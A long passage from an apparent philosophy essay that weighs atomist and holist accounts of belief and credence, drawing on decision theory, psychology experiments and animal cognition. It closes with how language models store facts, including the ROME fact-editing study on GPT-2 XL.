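These results fit holism in one respect, because a theorem gives a single measure covering all of a person's credences. Ramsey could not find the woman's credence in rain without first using her attitudes to coins and drinks. But the theorems do not show how credences are stored, and someone with a separate state for each credence could also satisfy their conditions.

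The philosopher Lyle Zynda objected in 2000 that even a theorem that yields a unique probability measure does not show that a person's degrees of belief are probabilities. If we multiply each of the woman's credences by 9 and add 1, her confidence in rain becomes 9.28 and her confidence that it is dry becomes 1.72. These numbers are not probabilities, since they add up to 11 and certainty is 10. But a theorist who subtracts 1 from each number before combining it with the woman's desires will predict the same choices as before. The measure was unique only because we had already decided to use probabilities and to combine them with desires in the usual way.

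This is a serious objection to using the theorems to prove that rational people's degrees of belief must add up as probabilities do. It is less of a problem for the holist, who can treat the two sets of numbers like Celsius and Fahrenheit readings of the same temperature. Schwarz, in *Are credences beliefs about probability?*, says that measuring credence from 0 to 1 is obviously a convention, and that logarithms of probabilities are more convenient for many purposes. The holist ascribes to the woman whatever the different scales have in common.

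Some philosophers also doubt that preferences reveal credences at all. Elizabeth Jackson quotes an example from Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg, in which people know that cockroaches are harmless but would rather leave the room than brush one off their desk. Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek imagined a Zen monk who is confident that he can see Everest and not K2. He is indifferent between all outcomes, so no bet could reveal his confidence. Eriksson and Hájek argued in 2007 that we should treat credence as a primitive concept, which we understand through its place in a theory and do not define in other terms. The theory would have to explain people's inferences and feelings as well as their choices. Jackson notes that Hájek has since given up this view.

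I think the monk shows that credence is not the same as a person's own preferences. He is less of a problem for Lewis, who characterizes a state by what it typically does, since most people with a state like the monk's would set off across the valley if they wanted to climb Everest. Even if credence is primitive, the monk might have one primitive state covering all the mountains or a separate one for each.

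### Confidence as comparison

The numbers can also come from comparisons. *Comparativists* think that being more confident of one thing than of another is basic, and that numerical credences summarise many such comparisons. Konek traces such explanations to Savage and Bruno de Finetti, among others. Bowen defended comparativism at length in 2026, and in her earlier talk she described comparative beliefs as "primitive and real". Stefánsson (2016) also holds that comparisons are psychologically real in a way that numerical degrees are not.

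The woman's numerical weights can be derived from comparisons alone. Suppose she has no numbers in her head but considers worlds 4 to 8 equally likely. She also considers world 2 exactly as likely as worlds 3 to 8 together, and world 1 exactly as likely as world 2 and worlds 4 to 8 together. Finally, she considers worlds 2 and 3 together exactly as likely as world 1 and worlds 4 to 8 together. If u is the total weight of worlds 4 to 8, then world 3 must weigh 2u, world 2 must weigh 3u and world 1 must weigh 4u. The total, 10u, must equal 1, so u is 0.1, which gives every weight in the table.

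People rarely have such convenient ties. Without them, many slightly different measures would fit a person's comparisons. Comparativists who want a single measure usually assume that she can also compare her situation with enough other things, such as the possible results of a long series of coin tosses. Bowen instead accepts that people often have no view about which of two things is more likely. She regards this as an advantage of comparativism, and it leads her to *imprecise* credences, which philosophers often represent by a set of measures instead of one.

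Comparativists also need to explain what it means to be *twice* as confident of one thing as of another. They might say that a person is twice as confident of heads on the first of two coin tosses as of heads on both if she thinks that the first toss can come up heads in two ways, followed by heads or followed by tails, and finds them equally likely. Irrational comparisons are harder to handle. If someone thinks that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, no probability measure fits her comparison. Elliott (2020), in *‘Ramseyfying’ Probabilistic Comparativism*, builds on a suggestion of Frank Ramsey's to develop a version of comparativism that requires less coherence.

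Schwarz finds comparativism attractive, but he thinks we need to say more about what "more confident" means, and that a full account would have to mention dispositions to act. If so, we still have to answer the questions about preferences even if we start from comparisons.

Comparativism is compatible with both atomism and holism, but it makes one simple form of atomism less plausible. If comparativism is true, the woman's credence of 0.74 in the trams depends on how it compares with her other credences, as a runner's position in a race depends on where the other runners are. No state could then have that number by itself. An atomist could reply that each comparison is stored separately, as a sentence like "Rain is more likely than trams". But 256 propositions make 32,640 pairs, so the atomist would have to say that most comparisons are tacit, as with beliefs.

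### A strength for each sentence

The most direct form of atomism about credence attaches a strength to each sentence in a person's head. Sturgeon's *The Tale of Bella and Creda* describes an imaginary thinker, Creda, who has a separate mental box for every degree of confidence. She is 0.74 confident that the trams are running because a sentence with that meaning is in her 0.74 box. If she becomes more confident, the sentence moves to a higher box.

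Schwitzgebel objected in 2002 that degrees of confidence make the problem of tacit belief worse. People have low or middling confidence in countless things they do not believe, and representationalists seem to need a representation for each of these too. An atomist can reply that she needed many of those representations anyway. Someone wondering whether the café is open must already have a mental sentence about it, and a degree of confidence is only a more precise attitude to the same sentence.

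Credences about things that nobody has considered need a different answer. *Dispositional representationalism* says that a person needs a representation for every credence that is active in her thinking, but that for her other credences she may have only a disposition to form one. Conditional credences can then be dispositions to become confident of one thing on learning another, so they do not need sentences of their own. But like other accounts that rely on dispositions to form representations, it has trouble distinguishing Nadia before her colleague's question from someone who has never thought about zebras and overcoats.

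Separate strengths also leave out how one sentence bears on another. Suppose Creda has only three sentences, with strengths of 0.92 for rain, 0.74 for the trams and 0.64 for the café. These numbers are compatible with any credence from 0.74 to 1 that the trams are running or the café is open. The woman with the eight worlds has a credence of 0.96, because she thinks her flatmate must have had somewhere dry to go. To match all her credences, Creda needs four more numbers, for combinations such as rain and trams together or for conditional credences.

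Atomists might regard this as an advantage, because real people often cannot say how confident they are of a combination. Creda can also be incoherent, because her boxes allow her to be 0.9 confident of rain and 0.3 confident that it is dry. No probability measure can describe this state. A holist would have to divide it into fragments, or say that the measure describes an ideal that Creda only roughly meets.

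### Probability in the content

Sturgeon's other imaginary thinker, Bella, has only a belief box. She is 0.74 confident that the trams are running because her belief box contains a sentence meaning that the *probability* that they are running is 0.74. This is appealing for atomists because they can explain credence without adding to their account of belief.

Andrew Moon and Elizabeth Jackson proposed a theory of this kind in 2020. On their view, someone's credence in a proposition is her belief about how probable it is on her evidence. This evidential probability can differ from the objective chance. *Belief about Probability* (Buchanan and Dogramaci 2024) gives an example in which the toss of a fair coin has already determined whether the next toss will use a two-headed or a two-tailed coin. The objective chance of heads on that next toss is now 0 or 1, but the evidential probability is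 one half for anyone who knows only how the coin was chosen.

One objection to Moon and Jackson's proposal is that it makes some disagreements disappear. Suppose the woman has heard the rain and thinks that rain is very probable, while her neighbour has seen only a sunny forecast and thinks it improbable. If each has a belief about what their own evidence supports, both may be right. Buchanan and Dogramaci answer that the truth of the neighbours' beliefs depends on evidence, but the beliefs are not *about* any evidence. They compare two children in different time zones who both believe that it is noon. Whether each child is right depends on the time zone, but neither needs to have heard of time zones. On their account, anyone who assesses a belief about probability should use their own evidence, so the woman should judge that her neighbour is wrong.

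Lennertz (2025), in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, argues that theories of this kind explain some complicated attitudes well. For example, Amy might think it 50 per cent likely that her package has arrived if it is at least twice as likely that her mailman is back from vacation as that the post office lost the package. It is simpler to say that Amy has an ordinary belief with a complicated content than to invent a special attitude with three contents for this case and another for the next, which would be strange. Lennertz notes a more promising alternative, the holist's, which starts from her entire credal state and treats the report as a constraint on it. He is unsure whether this approach can distinguish all the attitudes we want to distinguish, or describe people whose confidence does not fit any probability measure.

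A second story about Amy, from Konek, is a problem for the theory. A well-informed mathematician tells her that the package has arrived if and only if a certain mathematical claim is true. Amy knows that a perfect reasoner with her evidence would be certain either that the package has arrived or that it has not, but she cannot tell which. She might reasonably be about 50 per cent confident that it has arrived. Yet she does not believe that the evidential probability of its arrival is 50 per cent, because she knows that this probability is either 0 or 100 per cent.

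Lennertz replies that Amy may *accept* that the probability is 50 per cent without believing it. To accept something is to rely on it in some context without being committed to its truth, as a builder might assume the highest estimate when pricing a job. This is a reasonable description of Amy, but if her credence is an acceptance, we can no longer explain credence by what is in her belief box. Amy's confidence is also a problem for holists. The mathematical claim is true in every world or in none, so a measure over possible worlds would make her certain about the package as soon as she trusted the mathematician.

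Schwarz makes a more general objection to Buchanan and Dogramaci. He thinks we can understand someone who is confident of a claim while judging that the evidence is against it, whether or not she is rational. She says she is confident and accepts bets accordingly, but she admits that every relevant body of evidence makes the claim improbable. If being confident were just believing that the evidential probability is high, this description would make no sense.

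Schwarz suggests a repair that makes the truth of "The trams are probably running" depend on a probability measure instead of a body of evidence. He grants that we could then translate reports of credence into reports of belief about probability. But such a belief does not represent the world as being one way rather than another, and he suspects that we can understand it only by using the concept of credence. If so, the translation would not explain credence in terms of belief.

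He also thinks the theory would leave ordinary beliefs with no causal role. In standard decision theory, a person's credences and desires determine what she should do. If her credences are beliefs about probability, then her belief that the *probability* of rain is 0.92, rather than her belief that it is raining, helps explain why she takes an umbrella. I find this the most damaging objection for atomists, because the causal role of ordinary beliefs was one of their main reasons for wanting separate vehicles.

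### Whether Bella and Creda could be alike

Sturgeon assumes that thinkers like Bella and thinkers like Creda are both possible, and that each really has both beliefs and credences. He does not claim that actual people are like either of them. Bella has credences because her sentences about probability make her act, plan and reason as someone with those credences would. Creda has beliefs because she acts as a believer would when a sentence is in a high enough box. So whether a person has a certain credence is a separate question from how her head produces it.

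Sturgeon argues that the difference between Bella and Creda matters, because they could never have exactly the same beliefs and credences unless they had infinitely many. Suppose both believe that the tram is late, and Creda believes it by being 0.95 confident of it. Bella must then be 0.95 confident too, which for her means believing that the probability is 0.95. Creda must share this belief, which she can do only by having a high credence in it. Bella must match that credence by believing something about the probability of the claim that the probability is 0.95. Every step requires another, more complicated belief. No human has this endless series of beliefs, so at most one of the two could be a model of people.

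Sturgeon says that the argument applies only if each belief corresponds to one credence. It does not apply to looser views, on which the facts about someone's credences determine what that person believes only when taken together. A holist, who does not need to match individual beliefs with individual credences, can hold such a view.

Carr, in *Subjective Probability and the Content/Attitude Distinction*, questions whether it matters if we put the probability in the content or in the attitude. Like Schwarz, she treats contents as a kind of measurement. We choose which features of a person's state to record in the content and which in the attitude, and she thinks the choice depends on what is useful. On this view, "she believes that rain is 92 per cent probable" and "she is 92 per cent confident of rain" may describe the same psychological facts.

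Carr and Sturgeon disagree about less than it may appear. If someone found one box in Bella's head and a hundred in Creda's, she would have discovered a real difference between them. But the truth of our ordinary reports of how confident they are wouldn't depend on what she found. An atomist who thinks that credence reports describe the boxes has to explain why people can make these reports without knowing about the boxes.

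### Whether people have standing credences

Some philosophers doubt that people have credences, meaning degrees of confidence that stay with them between decisions. Richard Holton argues that limited creatures like us settle on outright beliefs because we could not keep track of the many open possibilities and their probabilities. He allows that people have doubts and can believe that a coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads. According to Jackson, these sceptics reject precise credences but agree that people are more confident of some things than of others.

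In *Uncertainty without all the doubt*, Norby argues against what he calls the *storage hypothesis*, that people have stable degrees of belief that explain their judgments and decisions in many different situations. He relies partly on experiments in which people's confidence in an event varied with its description. In one, Joseph Redden and Shane Frederick asked people about gambles on a fair six-sided die. One gamble paid $50 for an even number, and another paid $50 for a 1, a 4 or a 6.

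Each gamble wins on three of the six faces, but people found the bet on an even number more attractive and rated it as more likely to win. When the researchers then asked for the probability of winning, most people said 50 per cent for both. Even those who got this right tended to prefer the even number and to rate it as more likely. They seem to have had one degree of confidence when they gave a percentage and another when they compared the gambles.

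Norby also reports an experiment he ran with Jonathan Phillips. People learned that 90 per cent of objects with a certain feature belonged to a category called High. They then saw ten such objects in a row and could win a small prize by correctly answering whether all ten belonged to High. The chance of this is about 35 per cent (0.9¹⁰), so "no" was the better answer, but most people said yes. Norby thinks they ignored the small chance of an exception for each object, although they had learned about it and it was plainly relevant. People were more likely to say that at least one object was an exception when the researchers made them think of all ten together.

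Norby proposes that people store possibilities in memory without any degree of confidence attached. He calls this stored state a *proto-credence*. When people have to make a decision, they recall a few of these possibilities, partly by chance, and divide their confidence among them. For example, someone with a lottery ticket might plan next year's budget as though he were certain to lose, because the possibility of winning does not occur to him. If a friend then mentions the lottery, he will say that he might win, so his confidence has changed even though he has learned nothing new.

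*Doxastic Gradualism Without Credences* instead proposes that confidence is a feeling people have about their own thinking. This would easily explain why confidence varies from one occasion to the next. But even when someone is asleep or thinking about lunch, we say she is confident that her brakes work, so we cannot be ascribing only a feeling.

A holist can't answer Norby just by denying that credences are stored one by one. His storage hypothesis also includes the weaker claim that people behave *as if* they had stable credences, and his evidence counts against that too. Giving a person a different measure for every situation isn't enough either, since Norby, too, regards this as an empty redescription.

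The holist's account is stronger if she can say in advance which measure will guide which judgment. Elga and Rayo's access tables are meant to do this, and the experiments suggest some of the entries. For instance, mentioning typical ways an event could happen tends to make people think it more likely, while mentioning odd ones can make them think it less likely. Norby reports that people may think someone is less likely to buy a kitchen utensil if the question mentions strawberry slicers and oyster knives. A table with entries like these would have empirical content, since it could turn out to be wrong.

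The holist may also have to give up some precision. If the woman's confidence in rain varies between 0.85 and 0.95 depending on how someone asks, then no single number is her credence. She could still, on every occasion, be more confident of rain than of the trams, and confident enough to take an umbrella. When people report their confidence in everyday life, they usually claim no more than this. Holists can represent such a state by a set of probability measures that agree about large differences in confidence and disagree about small ones.

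A single measure must give the same number to "an even number" and "a 1, a 4 or a 6", whereas separate states could give these two sentences different strengths. Atomists may therefore think that the die experiment favours them, but the people in it had presumably never thought about a bet on a 1, a 4 or a 6 before. They could not have stored a strength for it, so they must have worked out how confident to be when they read the question.

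## What psychology shows about how people store beliefs

The people in the die experiment had to work out their confidence when they read the question, so their answers are weak evidence of what they had already stored. Better evidence comes from what people learn, forget and revise, especially whether they do so one fact at a time.

Suppose a woman hears that her library has moved across the river. If she stores her beliefs about it as separate sentences, she may give visitors the new address but still set off the old way herself. With a single mental map, moving the library would also correct her route. Similarly, if she forgets that the library is north of the station but remembers everything else about where the two buildings are, she probably stored that fact separately.

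These signs can mislead, because someone who stores beliefs as separate sentences might update them so quickly that she seems to store them as a map, or she might seem to have lost a fact that she just can't retrieve. In *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (Schwitzgebel 2022), Eric Schwitzgebel describes forgetting the surname of his college roommate's best friend. At first he could recall it, later he could only recognise it among alternatives, and eventually he lost it altogether. He thinks there was no precise moment when his belief ended.

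Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum would ask whether he lost the stored name or only his access to it, and they think experiments could distinguish the two. They also think timing people's answers can help separate stored beliefs from inferred ones, which Schwitzgebel doubted in Cynthia's case. But they don't claim that people always answer faster from stored beliefs. For example, someone may take longer to retrieve an old password than to infer that there are more atoms in the universe than there have been presidents called Bush.

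### Sorting cards and lying for a dollar

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that stored representations explain facts about belief that dispositionalists can only describe. One of their examples is an experiment Jerome Bruner and colleagues published in 1956. People asked to pick the spades and clubs out of a pack of cards were much faster and made fewer mistakes than people asked to pick out the cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts.

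People told to pick out spades and clubs make the same pile as people told to pick out non-diamonds and non-hearts, but they sort faster. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think this is because the two groups represent the task differently. The first group can recognise a spade and put it on the pile, while the second has to work out that a spade is neither a diamond nor a heart. A dispositionalist can say that one group was disposed to sort quickly and the other slowly, but this does not explain why.

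The result is also a problem for holists who use possible worlds. If someone knows what is in a pack of cards, the two instructions call for the same piles in every world they leave open. So the set of open worlds cannot explain the difference in speed, and the holist has to appeal to the vehicle. She can do this without becoming an atomist, because the experiment concerns an instruction that people were following at the time and does not show that they store a separate sentence for each of their beliefs about cards.

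Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also rely on research into *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict. In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had people turn knobs a quarter turn at a time until each was back where it started. They then paid the participants either $1 or $20 to tell others waiting to take part that the task was fun. When the participants later rated the task, those paid $1 said they liked it more than those paid $20 did.

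On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's explanation, $20 was a good enough reason to tell a small lie. People who had lied for $1 had no such excuse, so believing they had lied conflicted with their belief that they were good people. They removed the conflict by coming to believe that the task had been fun, which meant they had not really lied. On this account, particular beliefs conflict with one another, and people revise one of them.

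The experiment is evidence against the kind of holism on which people revise their beliefs only by ruling out worlds as evidence comes in, since a smaller payment is not evidence that turning knobs is fun. But a holist can drop that assumption and say that these people moved from one overall view of the afternoon to another that they found more comfortable. To find out whether they changed one stored belief or their overall view, an experimenter would also have to ask what else they now believed, such as whether the task was useful or whether the next participants would enjoy it.

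### Losing one feature at a time

In *The best game in town*, Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023) make the most extensive recent case for inner sentences. They set aside the old arguments from productivity and systematicity and look instead for six properties that they associate with a language-like format.

| Property | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Discrete constituents | Removing "square" from "That is a pink square object" leaves the other parts intact |
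| Role-filler independence | "John" is the same symbol whether John loves Mary or Mary loves John |
| Predicate–argument structure | A symbol for a property combines with a symbol for a thing to make something true or false |
| Logical operators | There are symbols for "not", "and", "or" and "if" |
| Inferential promiscuity | Inferences can use the representation automatically, without help from spoken language |
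| Abstract content | A symbol can stand for bottles in general, with no particular shape or colour |

A format can be language-like without having all six properties, but Quilty-Dunn and colleagues predict that the six will tend to occur together. Ordinary maps lack full role-filler independence. Moving a tree symbol on a map changes where the tree is shown relative to everything else, whereas "John" keeps its meaning when it moves to the end of a sentence.

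Their best evidence for separate parts comes from *object files*, representations that people use to track things they see. An object file stays linked to an object as it moves and stores some of its features in visual working memory, which briefly holds what someone has just seen. People forget an object's colour and its orientation independently. After seeing pictures of real objects, they may remember that a book was open but forget its colour, or the reverse. They also sometimes attribute a feature of one object to another. Some of these effects persist when experimenters prevent people from silently describing what they see, so those effects do not seem to depend on inner speech.

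A picture would not naturally lose one feature of an object and keep another, because the patch that shows a book's colour also shows its shape. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues point out that the evidence could have contradicted their view. Psychologists once thought that visual working memory stored an object's features as a unit. If it did, the features should have faded together.

Working memory can lose "the book was open" and "the book was red" separately, which is close to the evidence an atomist would like. But object files in working memory are short-lived, and people hold beliefs for years. An object file also carries several contents at once, and when it loses the colour, it still records an open book in a certain place. It therefore resembles one of Colin McGinn's bundles, with the addition that its members can drop out one by one.

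Longer-lasting memories provide some similar evidence. In a reply to the review, Johannes Mahr and Daniel Schacter describe an experiment in which people imagined events and later tried to remember them. How well people remembered what happened in an imagined event only weakly predicted whether they remembered setting it in the past or the future. Mahr and Schacter conclude that people represent an event's time separately from the event itself. But a "past" or "future" label is only part of a belief, and the scene it applies to may be as rich as a picture.

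### Conclusions that depend on an "if"

Psychologists have often assumed that people's automatic likes and dislikes are mere associations, which grow stronger whenever two things appear together. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues describe an experiment in which Kurdi and Dunham tested this assumption with statements about invented people. Participants read that if they saw a green circle, they could conclude that someone called Ibbonif was trustworthy, and if they saw a purple pentagon, they could conclude that he was malicious. They then saw one of the shapes.

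Participants who saw the pentagon came to dislike Ibbonif. On the simplest associative account, they should have felt neutral about him, because the instructions paired his name with one good word and one bad word. The dislike appeared both when the researchers asked about it directly and on the implicit association test, which infers attitudes from how quickly people sort words and names. Participants who read a conditional but never saw a shape formed no such attitude.

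In another version, the evidence did not support any conclusion about the invented person. Only people who had made the corresponding logical mistake on a separate question still changed their automatic attitudes.

De Houwer (2023), who supports the case for language-like representation, calls the representations behind such effects "units of information with a relational content". The main result does not require atomism, though the word "units" suggests it. On the holist's model, the instructions rule out worlds in which there is a pentagon and Ibbonif is trustworthy. Seeing the pentagon rules out the worlds without one, so he is malicious in every world that remains. On the same model, the people who made the logical mistake ruled out too many worlds. The experiment is good evidence against the simplest associative account, but it doesn't show whether people store each conditional separately.

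Lupyan (2023), in *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?*, objects that people would find reasoning with rules much easier if their minds ran on logical symbols. He raises similar objections about discrete constituents and role-filler independence, and concludes that the language-of-thought hypothesis is a better description of how human thought ought to work than of how it does work. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues agree that people make systematic mistakes, but they blame how the mind stores and uses beliefs rather than the format of thought. They also cite evidence that people respond to logic even when they aren't asked to. For example, people are slower to reject "Penguins fly" when it follows from premises they have just read (all birds fly, and penguins are birds) than when it doesn't.

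### Cups, cashews and the word "or"

Researchers can look for logical symbols in creatures without language by studying animals and infants. In one test, an experimenter hides a reward in one of two cups, then shows that one of them is empty. Many animals then choose the other cup, as do children as young as two. They might be reasoning "It is in A or B, and it is not in A, so it is in B", which would require something like inner symbols for "or" and "not".

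Shanon Mody and Susan Carey noticed a simpler explanation for how children pass the test with two cups. A child might think "maybe A" and "maybe B" as two unconnected thoughts, and drop the first when she sees that A is empty. To test this, they used four cups, with one reward in either A or B and another in either C or D. Once the child sees that A is empty, she should choose B, which is certain to contain a reward. If she only has unconnected thoughts, she has no reason to prefer B to C or D. Children aged two and a half, who pass the test with two cups, failed this one, while three-year-olds and five-year-olds passed. In a later study, a grey parrot called Griffin found a cashew on nearly every trial of a modified version, and did better than the five-year-olds.

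Griffin could have succeeded without a symbol for "or". At the start there are four possible arrangements of the rewards: A and C, A and D, B and C, or B and D. Once Griffin sees that A is empty, only the last two remain, and B contains a reward in both. A creature that keeps track of whole arrangements can therefore choose B just as reliably as one that reasons with sentences.

An experiment with chimpanzees fits this alternative quite well. Each chimpanzee could pull two ropes to reach two containers, or save effort by pulling one and letting the other container fall out of reach. The chimpanzees usually pulled both ropes when the containers were opaque, but only one when they could see where the food was. When they couldn't see the food, they seem to have kept two possibilities in mind at once. They could do this with a set of maps, one for each possibility, or with a sentence containing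 "or".

In *Do nonlinguistic creatures deploy mental symbols for logical connectives in reasoning?*, Carey (2023) finds no good evidence that animals or children who have not yet learned language make this kind of logical inference. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues accept that the question is open, but suspect that young children fail the harder tests because they have to remember too much. They point to a newer task with transparent gumball machines, in which three-year-olds chose correctly about 90 per cent of the time.

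Attah and Machery object more generally that the evidence in the review also fits other formats that Quilty-Dunn and colleagues accept, such as maps, images and associations. This objection seems strong against the evidence from cups and weaker against the evidence from object files, where memory could have failed in a different way but did not.

The prediction that the six properties occur together also needs refining. Sam McGrath and three colleagues point out in another reply that some of the properties depend on others. For example, nothing can have predicate–argument structure without discrete constituents, so finding both together is unsurprising. The properties would count in favour of an inner language only if they occurred together more often than this dependence guarantees.

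### Shortcuts and cells for places

*Thinking with maps* notes that many psychologists find it useful to attribute *cognitive maps* to people, chimpanzees, birds, rats and even bees. Their usual evidence is that an animal takes a shortcut it has never used before. An animal that had learned only a list of routes would have to go back the way it came, or follow one known route and then another.

It is hard to be sure that an animal's shortcut is new, because the animal may have gone that way when nobody was watching. Miller (2021), in *Taking shortcuts in the study of cognitive maps*, discusses a study that addressed this problem by tracking fruit bats from their first flight. The bats took new shortcuts within their home ranges and from places outside them. Miller says this meets an important criterion for having a cognitive map, but notes that in the eighth decade of the debate, researchers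 still mostly ask whether animals have such maps at all.

A map contains much more information than a typical list of sentences about the same places. A map of twenty landmarks needs only forty numbers to give their positions, two for each landmark, and these determine the distances between all 190 pairs. Moving one landmark generally changes its distances to the other nineteen. A list of sentences might give only 30 of the 190 distances.

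An atomist could answer that the animal has a list of *coordinates*, with one sentence for each landmark. This list would also determine every distance, so an animal that could do the geometry could find shortcuts. But then each landmark's position would have its own vehicle, while the beliefs we usually ascribe, such as that the fig tree is closer than the cave, would have none and would all be tacit. Shortcuts therefore don't refute relaxed atomism, though they make core beliefs look less like the things people say.

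Neuroscience provides more direct evidence about the vehicles. A *place cell* is a brain cell that becomes active when an animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. A *grid cell* becomes active at many points that form a regular pattern of triangles across the floor. John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel argued in 1978 that the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory, contains a map.

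A grid cell is active in many places, so its activity alone does not show where the animal is. As a simplified example, suppose that one cell is active every 3 metres along a corridor, another is active every 5 metres, and both are active at the entrance. They will next be active together 15 metres in. Knowing that both are active therefore rules out most of the locations where either one is active. Information about the animal's location is spread over many cells, and each cell helps to represent many locations, much as each weight in the sixteen-sentence network helped with many answers.

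This helps holists, because it shows that a brain can represent a large layout without a separate item for each fact about it. But the activity of these cells mainly indicates where the animal is now, whereas a person's belief that Collingwood is east of Fitzroy lasts even while she is asleep in another city.

The evidence is also mostly about space. Neuroscientists are investigating whether the parts of the brain that map space also organise other kinds of knowledge, such as who outranks whom in a group. If those parts do, a holist could extend the idea of a map to anything people can rank or place on a scale. It would still be unclear how to extend it to the belief that Sam thinks Cathy was lying, which has no obvious position on any scale.

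### How people store beliefs and what belief is

Schwitzgebel's reply to all of these experiments is that they might show how human brains make belief possible without showing what belief *is*. *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (Schwitzgebel 2012) distinguishes deep accounts of a property from superficial ones. A superficial account of being a cat mentions only what anyone can observe, such as fur, four legs and a tendency to chase mice. A deep account might require a certain evolutionary history. An exact duplicate of a cat that formed by chance out of loose matter would be a cat on the superficial account but not on the deep one.

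Schwitzgebel thinks we should prefer a superficial account of belief, and supports this with two imaginary cases. In one, a brain scanner finds a sentence in Andi's belief box that means that giraffes are born six feet tall. But Andi would guess that newborn giraffes are about three feet tall, and would be surprised if a zookeeper told her the real figure. Schwitzgebel thinks we would deny that she believes giraffes are born six feet tall.

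In the other case, aliens seem to value the metal molybdenum above gold. They trade two ounces of gold for one of molybdenum, enjoy the exchange and dream of going home with a shipload of molybdenum. We would say they value it more even if we knew nothing about their inner structure. If a scientist then found that they lacked the structure some theory required, Schwitzgebel thinks we should reject the theory rather than change our minds about the aliens.

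*The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* compares belief to extraversion and offers representationalists a compromise. Extraverts might all have a switch in their heads set to "E", but nobody needs to define extraversion by that switch. Likewise, perhaps everyone who believes something has a matching representation, but a theory of belief should not require one.

Mandelbaum defines belief by storage, so he thinks that people who hear the sentence "dogs are made of paper" store it and thereby believe it, even if they immediately reject it as absurd. He and Quilty-Dunn accept that their theory will often conflict with ordinary judgments about who believes what. Defining belief this way, like Fodor's decision to leave out idle beliefs, may suit a science of the mind, but it gives content atomists little help with ordinary reports of belief.

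In *Dispositionalism vs Representationalism* (2016), Schwitzgebel says he would abandon dispositionalism if scientists could point to the structure that a person has when she believes that her daughter is at school. This is hard to reconcile with the aliens, who might believe the same thing with a different structure. Perhaps he is best read as saying that we have some choice about what to call "belief", and that a neat enough discovery would give us a reason to choose differently.

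### Results that would embarrass either side

An atomist can accept that people and animals use maps to find their way, as long as people store enough of their other beliefs one at a time. She can also accept that a single object file contains several features, if a separate part of the file represents each feature and combines with a symbol for the object. A holist can accept everything experiments have shown about inner sentences, including that people use them to reason, since she claims only that belief does not require them.

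Atomists would have a serious problem if ordinary facts turned out not to be stored separately in memory. Suppose researchers taught people the layout of an unfamiliar town and later told them that the library had moved. Suppose also that everyone immediately changed all their routes and estimates, judged relations that should need several steps of inference as quickly as any others, and never forgot one relation without forgetting others that depended on the same positions. It would then be hard to maintain that they had stored each relation separately. If the same happened with history and gossip, relaxed atomists could count few beliefs as core beliefs.

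People who never connected the facts they had learned would be a bigger problem for holists. Suppose researchers told people in the morning when a train arrives, and in the afternoon when the last bus leaves, and then watched how they planned their evening. Nadia failed to connect two such facts until her colleague asked a question. If nearly everyone failed in this way with nearly every pair of facts, even with plenty of time and a good reason to think about them, holists would need almost as many belief states as there were facts. They could still say that each state represented a set of possible worlds, but a list of sentences would describe these people better.

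## What the two views say about artificial systems

Researchers can examine a language model more closely than anyone can examine a brain. They can record every number inside it while it answers a question, change some of the numbers and ask again. An atomist would use this access to look for a separate item for each thing the model seems to believe, such as an item whose only content is that the Space Needle is in Seattle. A holist would ask whether the whole system is organised and disposed to act as though the Space Needle were in Seattle, and would not be surprised if the same machinery also produced the model's answers about other towers and cities.

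A language model works on text divided into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers. In each layer, a process called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP then transforms each list separately. The model uses the final list to calculate how likely each possible token is to come next. The numbers it calculates for a particular text are its *activations*. Its *weights* are the numbers that determine how it calculates the activations, and they normally stay the same after training.

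Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, places a model's lasting beliefs in its weights and its active judgments in its activations. Relaxed atomists say that people store their core beliefs, so the best evidence for their view would come from the weights, but most of the research concerns activations.

### Editing a single fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for stored facts in GPT-2 XL, a tiny model by present standards. They ran the model three times on the start of a sentence, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". In the first run they recorded its activations. In the second they added random noise to the numbers representing "Space Needle", which tends to stop the model from giving the right answer. In the third they kept the noise but restored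 one activation to its value from the first run, to see how far this helped the model recover the answer.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activations only at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15 raised it by 8.7 points. The MLPs contributed much more to this recovery than attention did. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model processes the subject's name.

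They then tried to make the model place the Space Needle in Paris. An MLP contains a table of weights, W, which they treated as a memory that turns a *key* k into a *value* Wk. Here the key is a list of numbers that the MLP calculates when the model reads "Space Needle". They searched for a value v that would make the model complete the sentence with "Paris", then replaced W with W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where C describes how keys usually vary and Λ is a multiple of v − Wk, the difference between the new value and the old one. The new table turns k into exactly v and changes the values of other keys as little as possible.

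In a test with 7,500 false facts, the edited model almost always rated the false answer as likelier than the true one, and it did so for 96 per cent of rephrased sentences. For facts about similar subjects, which the edits should not have changed, it rated the right answer as likelier 75 per cent of the time, down from 78 per cent before editing. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine, but it still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as working in astronomy.

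This seems to support atomism, because an experimenter can change the model's answers about one man's work and leave nearly everything else alone. But the edits work in only one direction. Meng and colleagues point out that the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. The two sentences are true in exactly the same circumstances, so if the researchers had found the one vehicle with that content, a single edit would have changed both answers. The problem also arises in training. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), mention the *reversal curse*, in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to learn "B is A".

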